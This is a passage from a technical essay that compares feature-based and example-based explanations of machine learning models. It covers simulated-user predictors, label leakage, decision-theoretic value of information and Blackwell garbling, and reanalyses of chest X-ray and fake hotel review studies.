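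The researcher then trains a separate predictor for each type of explanation, and one more that receives no explanation. This step corresponds to the practice round of a user study. Each predictor that receives explanations learns how to use them from the correct answers. The researcher then compares the predictors' accuracy on new cases. The gain in accuracy over the predictor without an explanation estimates how much the explanation helps with that question.

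### Three tasks and their results

Chen and colleagues tried the procedure on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared LIME with Anchors, a method that gives a rule about a few features. When the rule holds, the model's prediction almost always stays the same.

The second task, counterfactual reasoning, is to judge whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. People did this task as a puzzle about furniture, judging whether a longer item would cost more. The third task is to detect an error in the training data, in which the average age replaces the ages of some high earners. Both tasks included SHAP and a GAM, a model that adds up one curve per feature, so its feature scores come directly from the curves.

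| Task | Explanation | Predictor's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | none | 88.7 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | none | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
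| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | none | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

The predictors in the first two tasks had 1,000 training cases. In the third, each display combined 1,000 people's records. For the second and third tasks, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 people per explanation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Whenever two predictors differed widely, the corresponding groups of people differed in the same direction.

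LIME and SHAP are both feature-based, but LIME is far better for counterfactual reasoning and SHAP is far better for finding the data error. The first result follows from what the scores measure. In the counterfactual task, each model's output formed either a peak or a valley along the feature in question. Suppose the output falls with the squared distance from a peak at 12, and the training data are spread evenly from 7 to 17. At 11 and at 13, the feature is one unit from the peak, so it contributes −1, compared with an average contribution of −25/3. SHAP therefore gives it a score of about +7.3 at both points, even though increasing the feature raises the output at 11 and lowers it at 13. LIME's coefficient is the slope of a straight line fitted close to the input, so it is positive at 11 and negative at 13.

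The refused loan applicant is a simpler example of this. Their income has a SHAP score of −6, although a higher income would raise the model's score.

SHAP may have misled people as well as failing to inform them, since their accuracy was below 50 percent. In pilot studies, several participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, which fits LIME but not SHAP. But the difference between the SHAP group and the group without explanations was not statistically significant.

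So an experimenter who compares examples with a feature-based explanation could get opposite results depending on which feature-based explanation they pick, and they have to base that choice on the question they want to answer.

The human figures for forward simulation are weaker evidence than the others. Chen and colleagues took them from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), where the figures for tabular data combine forward simulation with a second test, in which people predict the output for an altered input. In the forward test, people studied 16 explained cases and then predicted the output for new ones without explanations, whereas the SimEvals predictor received an explanation of each case it had to predict. Hase and Bansal also report forward simulation separately, for text and tabular data together, and there LIME's gain was 5.7 percentage points, plus or minus 9.

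None of the SimEvals experiments included an example-based method. Hase and Bansal had tested two: one showed the prototype most similar to the input, and the other showed a path of edits leading to a counterfactual example. Chen and colleagues left both out, saying that neither had beaten the standard methods. On tabular data, prototypes added only 1.7 points, but counterfactual paths added 5.3, slightly more than Anchors (5.0). Prototypes also produced the largest gain in the altered-input test, 9.5 points. These results do not isolate the effect of the example-based style, because the prototype display included feature scores and explained a different model.

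### Extending the procedure to examples

Chen and colleagues suggest encoding a counterfactual by placing the original and altered cases side by side, but they did not test this. The rest of this extension, including the joint-display and cross-prediction tests, is an inference from the definitions of the two explanation styles and of equivalence for a given question.

The predictor can take retrieved cases as additional lists of features. The refused applicant's file has three numbers, and the SHAP scores add three more. Past applicants A and B add six, or eight if the display includes the model's score for each. If users see the nearest case first, the encoding should keep that order. If the order is arbitrary, the predictor can process each case separately and add up the results, as the network of Chen and colleagues does with sets of cases.

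Whether to include labels depends on what users will see. Showing A and B without labels, with the model's scores, or marked "defaulted" gives three different explanations, and a researcher who has not chosen a display should test all three.

The researcher also has to decide how many models to use. If every pair comes from the same model, the correct answer in forward simulation depends on the input alone, so a predictor with enough training cases can learn the model without using the explanation. In the census task, accuracy without explanations rose from 82.3 percent with 16 training cases to 88.7 percent with 1,000. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the counterfactual task by training 10,000 models, one for each pair. A comparison of feature-based and example-based explanations could do the same, giving each model its own training set from which to retrieve examples.

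The comparison then needs four conditions: no explanation, feature scores, examples, and both. All four should use the same inputs and questions, and each predictor should get the same amount of tuning.

### What a joint display can show

Feature scores and examples can improve a predictor's accuracy equally while helping with entirely different cases. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts a model's decisions for 60 of 100 new applicants from their files alone, and for 80 when it is also given either feature scores or examples. The feature scores might have helped with 20 applicants who have large debts, and the examples with 20 others who changed jobs recently.

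Showing both explanations can expose this. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ideal reader, who makes the best possible use of a display (the rational benchmark extends this idea to decisions). An ideal reader can always ignore half of a display, so

$$A(\text{both}) \ge \max\{A(\text{features}),\, A(\text{examples})\}$$

If the feature scores could be computed from the input and the examples, adding them to the examples would give the ideal reader nothing new, and $A(\text{both})$ would equal $A(\text{examples})$. So if $A(\text{both})$ is higher, the scores contain relevant information that the examples lack. The same argument applies to adding examples to the feature scores. In the imaginary case, a predictor with both displays would get 100 applicants right, so each explanation contains relevant information that the other lacks.

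| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Features and examples tie, and both together do better | Each contains relevant information that the other lacks |
| Features beat examples, and both together only match features | The examples add nothing measurable to the features for this question |
| All three tie below 100 percent | No sign of a difference for this question |
| All three are close to 100 percent | Nothing, because a difference would have no room to appear |
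| Both together do worse than one alone | The predictor needs more training data or a better design |

As the last two rows show, the predictor reached 100 percent with LIME and 99.3 percent with SHAP in the census task, but the two were 35 points apart in the counterfactual task. The census result alone is therefore not enough to treat them as interchangeable. When scores are this close to the maximum, a researcher can ask harder questions or have the predictor estimate the model's exact score instead of its decision.

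Even a tie below the ceiling applies only to the question tested. For instance, a predictor given applicants A and B could do as well as one given the feature scores on a question about years in the job, but worse on a question about income.

Unlike an ideal reader, a trained predictor may do better with both displays because it has not learned to calculate from the examples what the feature scores provide directly. That gain would reflect a computational difference in Simon's sense, not an informational one. If the gain shrinks steadily as the training set grows, this explanation is more likely. A useful control is to pair each input with its own examples and another input's feature scores. This keeps the display the same size but removes the scores' information about the case, so any remaining gain must have another source.

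### Predicting one explanation from the other

A researcher can also apply Simon's test of informational equivalence directly. One predictor receives the input and the examples and must reproduce the feature scores. Another receives the input and the feature scores and must identify the examples, for instance by picking the displayed case from a list of 100 training cases.

Based on the small ridge regressions, a good predictor given every training case and its target should reproduce the feature scores almost exactly, but one given the feature scores must sometimes fail to reproduce the example-based explanation. If that explanation included only two neighbours, the predictor would fail in both directions.

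Both results need a baseline in which the predictor receives only the input. Nearest neighbours resemble the input by design, so a predictor can often roughly predict them without any feature scores. Only an improvement over this baseline shows that one explanation contains information about the other.

Cross-prediction is stricter than the joint display because it does not depend on a question, but this also makes failures harder to interpret. A predictor might fail to recover a past applicant's exact income when that income is irrelevant to what a user needs to know. But small errors can matter a great deal for applicants close to the bank's threshold of 50. One way to check whether the errors matter is to replace the real feature scores with the reconstructed ones and see whether accuracy on the users' question drops.

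### Label leakage

An explanation can help a predictor by revealing the model's output without conveying why the model produced it. This is called label leakage. In forward simulation, for example, a reader can calculate the output by adding the SHAP scores to the base value.

Leakage accounts for part of LIME's success in the census task, where the display included the output of LIME's linear approximation as well as the feature weights. With the weights alone, the predictor's accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 percent with 1,000 training cases, and from 94.2 to 86.3 percent with 16. The predictor without explanations reached 82.3 percent with 16 cases, so most of LIME's advantage at that size came from the approximation's output.

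Example-based explanations can also leak the model's output, either through a counterfactual, as with the refused loan, or through labelled neighbours that share the input's prediction. A forward-simulation comparison of feature-based and example-based explanations may therefore measure which style leaks more.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a way to correct for leakage. They have a predictor guess the model's output from the explanation alone, and count the explanation as leaking if the guess is right. They then compute the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the mean of the two. They regard leakage as something that distorts the measurement, not as a sign that an explanation is bad.

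The correction only partly removes the effect of leakage. If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 add nothing, the plain average gain is 36 points and the corrected average is still 20, even though the explanations help only where they leak. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging. Reporting the gain for each group separately is safer.

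It is better still to design the test to prevent leakage. Hase and Bansal did this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Chen and colleagues did it in the counterfactual task by showing the model's output in every condition and asking about something else.

### Predictors that are too weak or too strong

A predictor can fail even when the explanations contain the information it needs. In the counterfactual task with LIME, Chen and colleagues' neural network reached 94.5 percent accuracy after 16 training cases. When they replaced it with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines decision trees, accuracy was 48 percent after 16 cases and 99.6 percent after 64. A researcher who used LightGBM and stopped at 16 cases would have wrongly concluded that LIME was useless.

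The encoding can cause the same mistake. In the data-error task with 100 records per display, the network that added up its results for each record reached 99.8 percent with SHAP. A version that joined the records into one long list reached 57.9 percent with the same amount of data and needed 4.5 times as much to reach 99.5 percent.

This risk is greater for examples than for feature scores, because examples usually involve more numbers and the predictor has to learn to compare cases before it can use them. The researcher should therefore plot accuracy against the number of training cases and compare the styles only once both curves have flattened. The accuracy at which a curve flattens is evidence about how much information the explanations contain, while the speed at which it flattens depends on how easily that predictor can use the display, which may differ from how easily people can use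 it.

A predictor can also be much better than people at using an explanation, because it processes every decimal and doesn't mix up columns. Participants in the pilot studies struggled with three or more features, so the furniture task had only two. Even then, people given LIME averaged 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 99.7 percent for the predictor. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a predictor's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

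Weakening the predictor to match people would be a mistake when measuring information, because the gap between their results helps show why people do badly. If the predictor does well with a display and people do badly, the information is there but people are not extracting it. If both do badly even though the predictor was thoroughly trained, the problem is more likely to be the display.

### Language models as simulated users

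A predictor trained from scratch lacks the background knowledge that people have about loans or furniture. Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models, which have some of this knowledge, as stand-ins for people. They give the model the same material and questions as a participant, usually without training it further.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this method to compare feature attributions put into words with rationales that a model writes about its own answers. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with each pair about the same passage. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered all the questions. GPT-5-mini, simulating a user, received the first question and the model's answer, and predicted the model's answer to the second question. It made this prediction both with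 and without an explanation of the first answer.

The table gives the gain from each explanation, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
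| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The study shows how much the form of a feature-based explanation matters. Adding a word to the sentence reduced the gain for all three models, although the longer display contained everything in the shorter one. An ideal reader could not do worse with more information, so GPT-5-mini's results cannot directly measure what the displays contain. The study does not compare features with examples, because neither kind of explanation it tested shows other cases.

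Some of the gain probably has little to do with the model being explained. The prompts that Hong and Roth print include the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a sentence quoted from the passage, or reasoning that describes it, may help GPT-5-mini answer the second question itself. Randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy in predicting Llama-3 by 4.5 points, which is consistent with this, although the most influential sentence did much better. Reasoning written by one model also helped predict the others. Mistral's reasoning raised accuracy for Llama-3 by 19.0 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama-3's own. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the model. Including the passage in every condition would separate the two more clearly.

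The ranking also depended on the simulated user. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from step-by-step reasoning for Llama-3 was still 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence dropped from 16.9 to 3.9. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each larger model, with or without explanations as additional training data. Sentence attributions made almost no difference, while step-by-step reasoning helped by 15.3 points for Llama-3 and 3.3 for Mistral. This test measures something different, because the small model received no explanations when making predictions.

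*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem, caused by background knowledge, in text classification. The test cases were chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them. A simulated user who always gave the true label would therefore match the classifier 50 percent of the time. Language models that received only a task description and the class names matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. They must therefore have agreed with at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs.

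Explanations then added little, whether they were word attributions, written rationales or descriptions of concepts inside the classifier. On one set of biographies, the average score was the same whether the description of the concept behind "dentist" was misleading or sensible. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues suspect that the simulated users mostly solved the classification task themselves, but don't claim that the explanations went unused. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. The language models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

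Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", a remedy that *ConSim* (2025) used in an earlier test of concept explanations, rewards label leakage. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed this by adding a dummy explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon", and so reveals which class each label stands for. It beat every real method. Retrieved examples would presumably have the same advantage, since a surgeon's biography marked "Class_0" also reveals what the label means. A test of feature-based and example-based explanations should therefore include such a dummy explanation and use tasks that the language model cannot already solve.

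There is still little evidence on whether simulated users agree with real ones. *ConSim* describes its simulated users as an approximation that can motivate human studies but not replace them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that the first demonstration with explanations, by De Bona and colleagues in 2024, reproduced the conclusions of a single user study. The 2026 paper extends the comparison to five studies and 14 models, and examines how closely the models' rankings of explanations match people's. Outside explainable AI, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately.

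A language model used as a simulated user may favour feature-based or example-based explanations for reasons people don't share. For instance, it can process twenty retrieved cases as easily as two, whereas a person may stop reading after the third. Even if the model agreed with people on several feature-based displays, it might still differ from them on example-based ones, so a researcher would need to compare it with people on both.

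## Comparing what explanations are worth for a decision

The accuracy of a trained predictor measures how well an explanation answers one question when every mistake counts the same. But when people act on a decision aid, some mistakes are worse for them than others. A bank, for example, may lose more by lending to someone who defaults than by turning away a good customer. Decision theory measures the value of information when mistakes differ in this way, and it defines exactly what it means for two explanations to be equivalent for a given question.

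### The value of a signal

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this theory to explanations. It defines a decision task by the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, the available actions, and a utility for each combination of action and state. A signal is anything the decision-maker observes before acting, such as an applicant's file, the model's prediction or an explanation. Calculating a signal's value also requires the joint distribution of signals and states, which gives the probability of each signal occurring together with each state.

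The rational benchmark of a signal $V$ is the expected utility of an ideal agent who knows this distribution, observes the signal, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V = v\big]\Big]$$

$R_V$ is the highest average payoff an agent can get when it sees only $V$. The baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the average payoff from the best single action, chosen using only the prior. The value of information of $V$ is $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

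Suppose a bank earns 1 when a borrower repays, loses 1 when a borrower defaults and gets 0 when it refuses a loan. If 60 percent of applicants would repay, then without any signal the bank does best by lending to everyone, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per applicant. Suppose a loan officer then learns whether each applicant's debt is low or high. Half have low debt, and 90 percent of these would repay, compared with 30 percent of the others. The officer should lend only to applicants with low debt, which earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on half the applicants and nothing on the rest. The benchmark is therefore 0.4 per applicant, and knowing the debt level is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

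The predictors in SimEvals estimate a benchmark of this kind, where the utility is accuracy and the state is the answer to the user's question.

### Blackwell's ordering

A signal can be valuable for one task and useless for another. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when we can rank two signals without choosing a task. A signal $Q$ is a garbling of a signal $P$ if we can produce $Q$ from $P$ alone, possibly with added noise. For example, if $P$ reveals whether an applicant will repay, a report that randomly misstates $P$ 20 percent of the time is a garbling of $P$.

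*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of Blackwell's theorem in which $P$ is at least as useful as $Q$ to every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. The "if" direction holds because anyone who has $P$ can produce $Q$ from it and then act as they would have acted on $Q$.

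Conversely, if $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, then $Q$ is worth more in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. The decision rules that $P$ makes possible form a convex set, so a plane can separate the set from any rule outside it. The plane's coefficients serve as the utilities of the decision problem.

Two explanations are equally useful for every decision about a state exactly when each is a garbling of the other. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) calls such signals Blackwell equivalent. This gives a precise meaning to equivalence for a given question and background, since the question fixes the state and the background fixes the distribution.

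Equal value on a single task is a much weaker finding. Suppose the state consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A feature-based explanation reveals the first bit and an example-based explanation reveals the second. The table gives an ideal agent's chance of answering correctly.

| Task | No explanation | Feature-based | Example-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess both bits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
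| Guess the first bit | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Guess the second bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess whether the bits match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

An experimenter who tested only the first task would find that two explanations with nothing in common are equally valuable, but the second and third tasks show the difference between them. According to *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021), if two utility functions rank two signals in opposite orders, neither signal can be a garbling of the other.

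In the last task, neither explanation has any value alone, but together they provide all the available value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use this case to warn that the value of combined signals cannot be determined from the value of each signal alone.

Blackwell equivalence is looser than Simon's informational equivalence. Suppose a question's answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a feature-based and an example-based explanation each point to the right answer 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Each is a garbling of the other, because garbling only has to reproduce how often the signal is right, not the particular signal a user saw. The two are equally useful for every decision when shown alone, even though nobody could reconstruct one from the other.

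Showing both styles of explanation can help even if they are proven equally useful for every decision. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. If each explanation alone is right 80 percent of the time, a user who sees only one should abstain, because answering scores 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 on average. Suppose also that the two explanations agree and are right 64 percent of the time, and agree and are wrong 4 percent of the time. A user who sees both and answers only when they agree scores 0.64 − 9 × 0.04 = 0.28 on average.

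Blackwell equivalence is still a strict requirement. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's order is demanding and leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For most pairs of explanations, we should expect each to be better for some decisions.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use Blackwell's theorem to prove a result that seems to make explanations pointless. If an ideal agent has the input $X$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, adding an explanation $Z$ computed from them does not raise the benchmark:

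$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The agent could have produced $Z$ from what they already had, so the signal with $Z$ is a garbling of the signal without it, and $Z$ adds nothing. If $X$ includes everything the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either.

Feature-based and example-based explanations are equivalent for this agent only because both are worth zero. Even learning that past applicants A and B defaulted would not change the agent's estimate, because the agent already knows the exact probability that someone with the refused applicant's file will default.

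No loan officer knows that probability. Suppose an officer thinks the default rate among such applicants is either 20 or 60 percent, with equal probability. The officer then estimates a 40 percent chance of default and, with the payoffs above, would lend. Two defaults are nine times as likely under the higher rate (0.36 against 0.04), so after seeing that A and B defaulted, the officer gives that rate a probability of 90 percent. This raises the estimate to 56 percent, so the officer should refuse. Averaged over all possible outcomes for A and B, seeing them raises the officer's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.224.

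This assumes that the bank chose A and B only because they were similar to the applicant. If it had searched for similar applicants who defaulted, the officer would have learned almost nothing from their defaults.

In terms of the proof, the explanation depends on the bank's model and records as well as the input and the prediction. The framework treats the model and records as fixed and known, but for a user who does not know them, an explanation can contain new information. The feature scores can also contain new information for this officer, because the model learned from the same records. To draw a conclusion about default from the scores, however, the officer would have to know how well the model predicts default.

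The framework's examples of loans and illness also assume that the user wants to know something about the world, but an auditor may want to know something about the model. Explanations are valuable to such an auditor only if the auditor doesn't already know the model's formula, because anyone who knows the formula can work out the answer to any question about the model.

An auditor thinks the bank is equally likely to use the formula from the loan example or a cruder one, 52 minus debt. Both give the refused applicant a score of 38, so the auditor cannot tell from the file and the score which one the bank uses. The SHAP scores would identify the formula, because those for income, debt and years in the job are −6, −12 and −3 under the original formula and 0, −6 and 0 under the cruder one. Applicant B's score would also identify it if the bank showed it, since B would score 40 under one formula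 and 37 under the other. If the bank shows only that A and B defaulted, the auditor learns nothing about which formula it uses, although these examples helped the loan officer.

Guo and colleagues ran an audit in which the task was to tell which of two language models had produced a text. They had trained one model on toxic comments and the other without them. The explanations described up to five internal features, or patterns in a network's activity. With three or more features, the explanation alone gave an ideal agent about 96 percent of the available gain. But the accuracy of a language model standing in for human auditors improved by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five.

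People also process what they know less well than the ideal agent does. Guo and colleagues describe a user who takes in only a noisy version of the input, and an explanation may make the relevant parts easier for this user to extract. Another user has sound beliefs but chooses badly, and an explanation may help them judge when to follow the prediction. Guo and colleagues argue that a user who has no idea how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related can benefit only if the explanation directly contains information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

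### Three values of an explanation

The ideal agent cannot distinguish between explanations once it knows the input, so Guo and colleagues define three values that a researcher can compare with each other.

| Value | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | The most anyone could gain by using the input perfectly |
| Human-complementary | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | The part of that gain which people's decisions without the explanation don't already capture |
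| Behavioural | $B - B_{\neg \mathcal{E}}$ | How much better people actually do with the explanation than without it |

The theoretic value depends only on the task and the input, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is small, a researcher can drop the task before recruiting anyone. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value into an independent part, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, which an agent could gain from the explanation without seeing the input, and a remainder, $R_X - R_Z$, which requires the input.

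For the human-complementary value, the researcher first collects the decisions people make without the explanation, $A^H$, and gives them to the ideal agent as a signal. If loan officers already refuse everyone with high debt, their decisions contain the information about debt, and an explanation that only points to debt adds little. The independent part is now $R_{A^H \cup Z} - R_{A^H}$. If people also know things that are missing from the recorded input, such as how a patient looks, the upper limit has to include their decisions as well as the input.

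The behavioural value comes from a randomised experiment. It is negative when an explanation makes people's decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, because simply telling participants the prior would have helped.

### Neighbours against feature scores for chest X-rays

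Guo and colleagues compare the two styles of explanation directly in a medical example. A physician sees a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy on a sick patient is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth 0.5 either way. The physician should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds 0.5. The data come from MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records, and the disease is a heart problem that Guo and colleagues inferred from blood tests.

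Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the disease and explained it with LIME, with SHAP, with the nearest case that had the same prediction, and with the nearest case that had a different one. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline. Both kinds of nearest case had a larger independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all four were well below 0.12. None added much to the human decisions, but these were not real biopsy decisions. The researchers derived them by applying a rule to radiologists' reports.

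The ranking measures how useful each explanation would be to an ideal physician who could not see the X-ray. A neighbouring X-ray resembles the patient's own, so it may preserve much of what the original shows. Once the ideal physician sees the original, none of the four explanations adds any value. The result is therefore poor evidence that doctors would decide better with neighbours than with heatmaps.

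The ranking may also depend on how Guo and colleagues simplified the signals. Almost every X-ray is unique, and if a signal occurs only once in the data, an agent who learns from those data can match it to its outcome and score perfectly. To prevent this, they coarsened the signals, treating each group of similar ones as a single signal. They grouped the explanations first, then grouped the inputs within each combination of explanation group and prediction. The explanation and the prediction therefore remain garblings of the coarsened input. They tried many numbers of groups and, among the combinations that scored almost as well on test data as on training data, kept the one with the best overall score.

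Coarsening explanations by merging some of their values can reverse which one is more useful for a decision. Suppose half of all patients are ill. A feature-based explanation has four equally common values, for which the probabilities of illness are 90, 10, 90 and 10 percent. An example-based explanation has two values, with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. An ideal agent would diagnose 90 percent of patients correctly with the first explanation and 70 percent with the second. But if an algorithm merges the feature-based explanation's first two values into one group and its last two into another, half the patients in each group are ill, and accuracy drops to 50 percent, below the 70 percent for the example-based explanation.

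Something similar could happen with real explanations, because heatmaps and X-rays lose different details when grouped. The algorithm also chooses the number of groups by how well the grouped inputs predict the disease, which may favor some explanations over others. Repeating the comparison with different groupings would show whether the ranking of explanations changes.

An explanation's worth also depends on the utilities in the decision. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 are ill. A feature-based explanation identifies 20 of the ill patients with certainty, and an example-based explanation identifies 20 of the healthy ones. The table shows the rational benchmark for three different utilities of not ordering a biopsy.

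| Utility of no biopsy | No explanation | Feature-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The two explanations are equally useful at 0.5, the value used in the medical example. If unnecessary biopsies matter less than that, the example-based explanation is more useful because it is enough to rule some patients out. If they matter more, physicians need near-certainty before ordering a biopsy, which only the feature-based explanation provides.

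A researcher who is unsure of the utilities can check all of them. Any decision about a yes-or-no state can be broken down into a mixture of simple decisions, each with a single probability at which the best action changes. If one signal is at least as good as another at every such threshold, it is at least as good for every decision about that state. Guo, Wu and colleagues ran this check on five models that predict disease from chest X-rays, moving the threshold in steps of 0.01. One model was the most informative at every threshold they tested. The same check would also work for comparing explanations, and it requires no new participants.

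### Detecting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested feature-based and example-based explanations on people. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. The data were 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 that paid workers had made up. A linear model that used only the words in a review classified 87 percent of the 320 held-out reviews correctly.

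Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews. The feature-based explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. All ten had the same colour, whichever class they favoured, so that the heatmap did not reveal the prediction. The example-based explanation showed the most similar deceptive review and the most similar genuine review from the training data, with their labels.

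| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| Model's prediction | 61.9 |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

When participants did not see the model's prediction, heatmaps improved their accuracy slightly but significantly. The improvement from examples was not significant, nor was the difference between heatmaps and examples (p = 0.069). Participants who saw only examples took the longest of any group, 14.4 minutes on average, which fits Lai and Tan's expectation that reading two more reviews would take more effort.

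The heatmaps may have worked only because of the practice reviews. One deceptive review had "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) later tested tutorials that teach people such patterns before they start.

When participants saw the prediction, heatmaps outperformed examples by 2.8 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about 3.1 points if the 1,600 judgments in each group are treated as independent, but the true margin is probably wider because each participant made 20 judgments. The study therefore doesn't show which style is better for this task, or that the two are equally good.

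Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data to estimate each explanation's behavioural value, the gain in accuracy over seeing the prediction alone. They included a third condition from the original study, in which Lai and Tan had highlighted the same number of words at random.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
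| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Random highlighting adds no information to a review that participants can already read, whatever they know about the model. It still produced most of the gain that real heatmaps did, so a researcher who had tested only real heatmaps would probably have credited the whole 0.10 gain to the heatmaps' content.

The likely explanation is that any added detail makes people follow the model more. With real heatmaps, participants agreed with the model on 78.7 percent of reviews, significantly more than the 73.4 percent with random ones. Following an accurate model raises accuracy even for someone who can't tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones. A participant who agreed with the model on a random 78.7 percent of reviews would be right 0.787 × 87 + 0.213 × 13 = 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the heatmap group.

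Participants in both the heatmap and examples groups followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant in either group. If the model had been right only half the time, following it more often regardless of whether each prediction was correct would not have helped them.

Lai and Tan had no matching control for examples, such as two randomly chosen reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 0.08 came from the content of the examples and how much from having something extra on the screen.

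Guo and colleagues' other estimates help explain why all three conditions improved accuracy. Decisions made without explanations captured at most about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The independent values of the heatmaps and examples were roughly 40 to 50 percent of the theoretic value, and their independent human-complementary values were 26 to 39 percent of the total human-complementary value.

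A second reanalysis looked at a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations offered almost nothing beyond people's own decisions, changing accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. If the researchers had known this in advance, they could have avoided running a comparison in which any explanation had little room to help.

The benchmarks for the hotel reviews are less certain than the behavioural results. Guo and colleagues advise researchers who coarsen signals to show participants the same coarsened versions, because people who see more detail might beat the benchmark. But Lai and Tan's participants had read the full reviews years earlier.

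The original data also didn't include the explanations that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues regenerated them. They chose the two examples by the model's predicted labels, whereas Lai and Tan had described one genuine and one deceptive review. They describe the heatmaps as LIME in the main text, but in the appendix they describe using the ten largest model weights, as in the original study.

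### Pointing people to what they miss

If explanations help by supplying information that people fail to use, a designer could select that information deliberately. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this idea with 421 participants, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the features were hard to use because the researchers had rescaled them and renamed them "Feature X" and "Feature Y".

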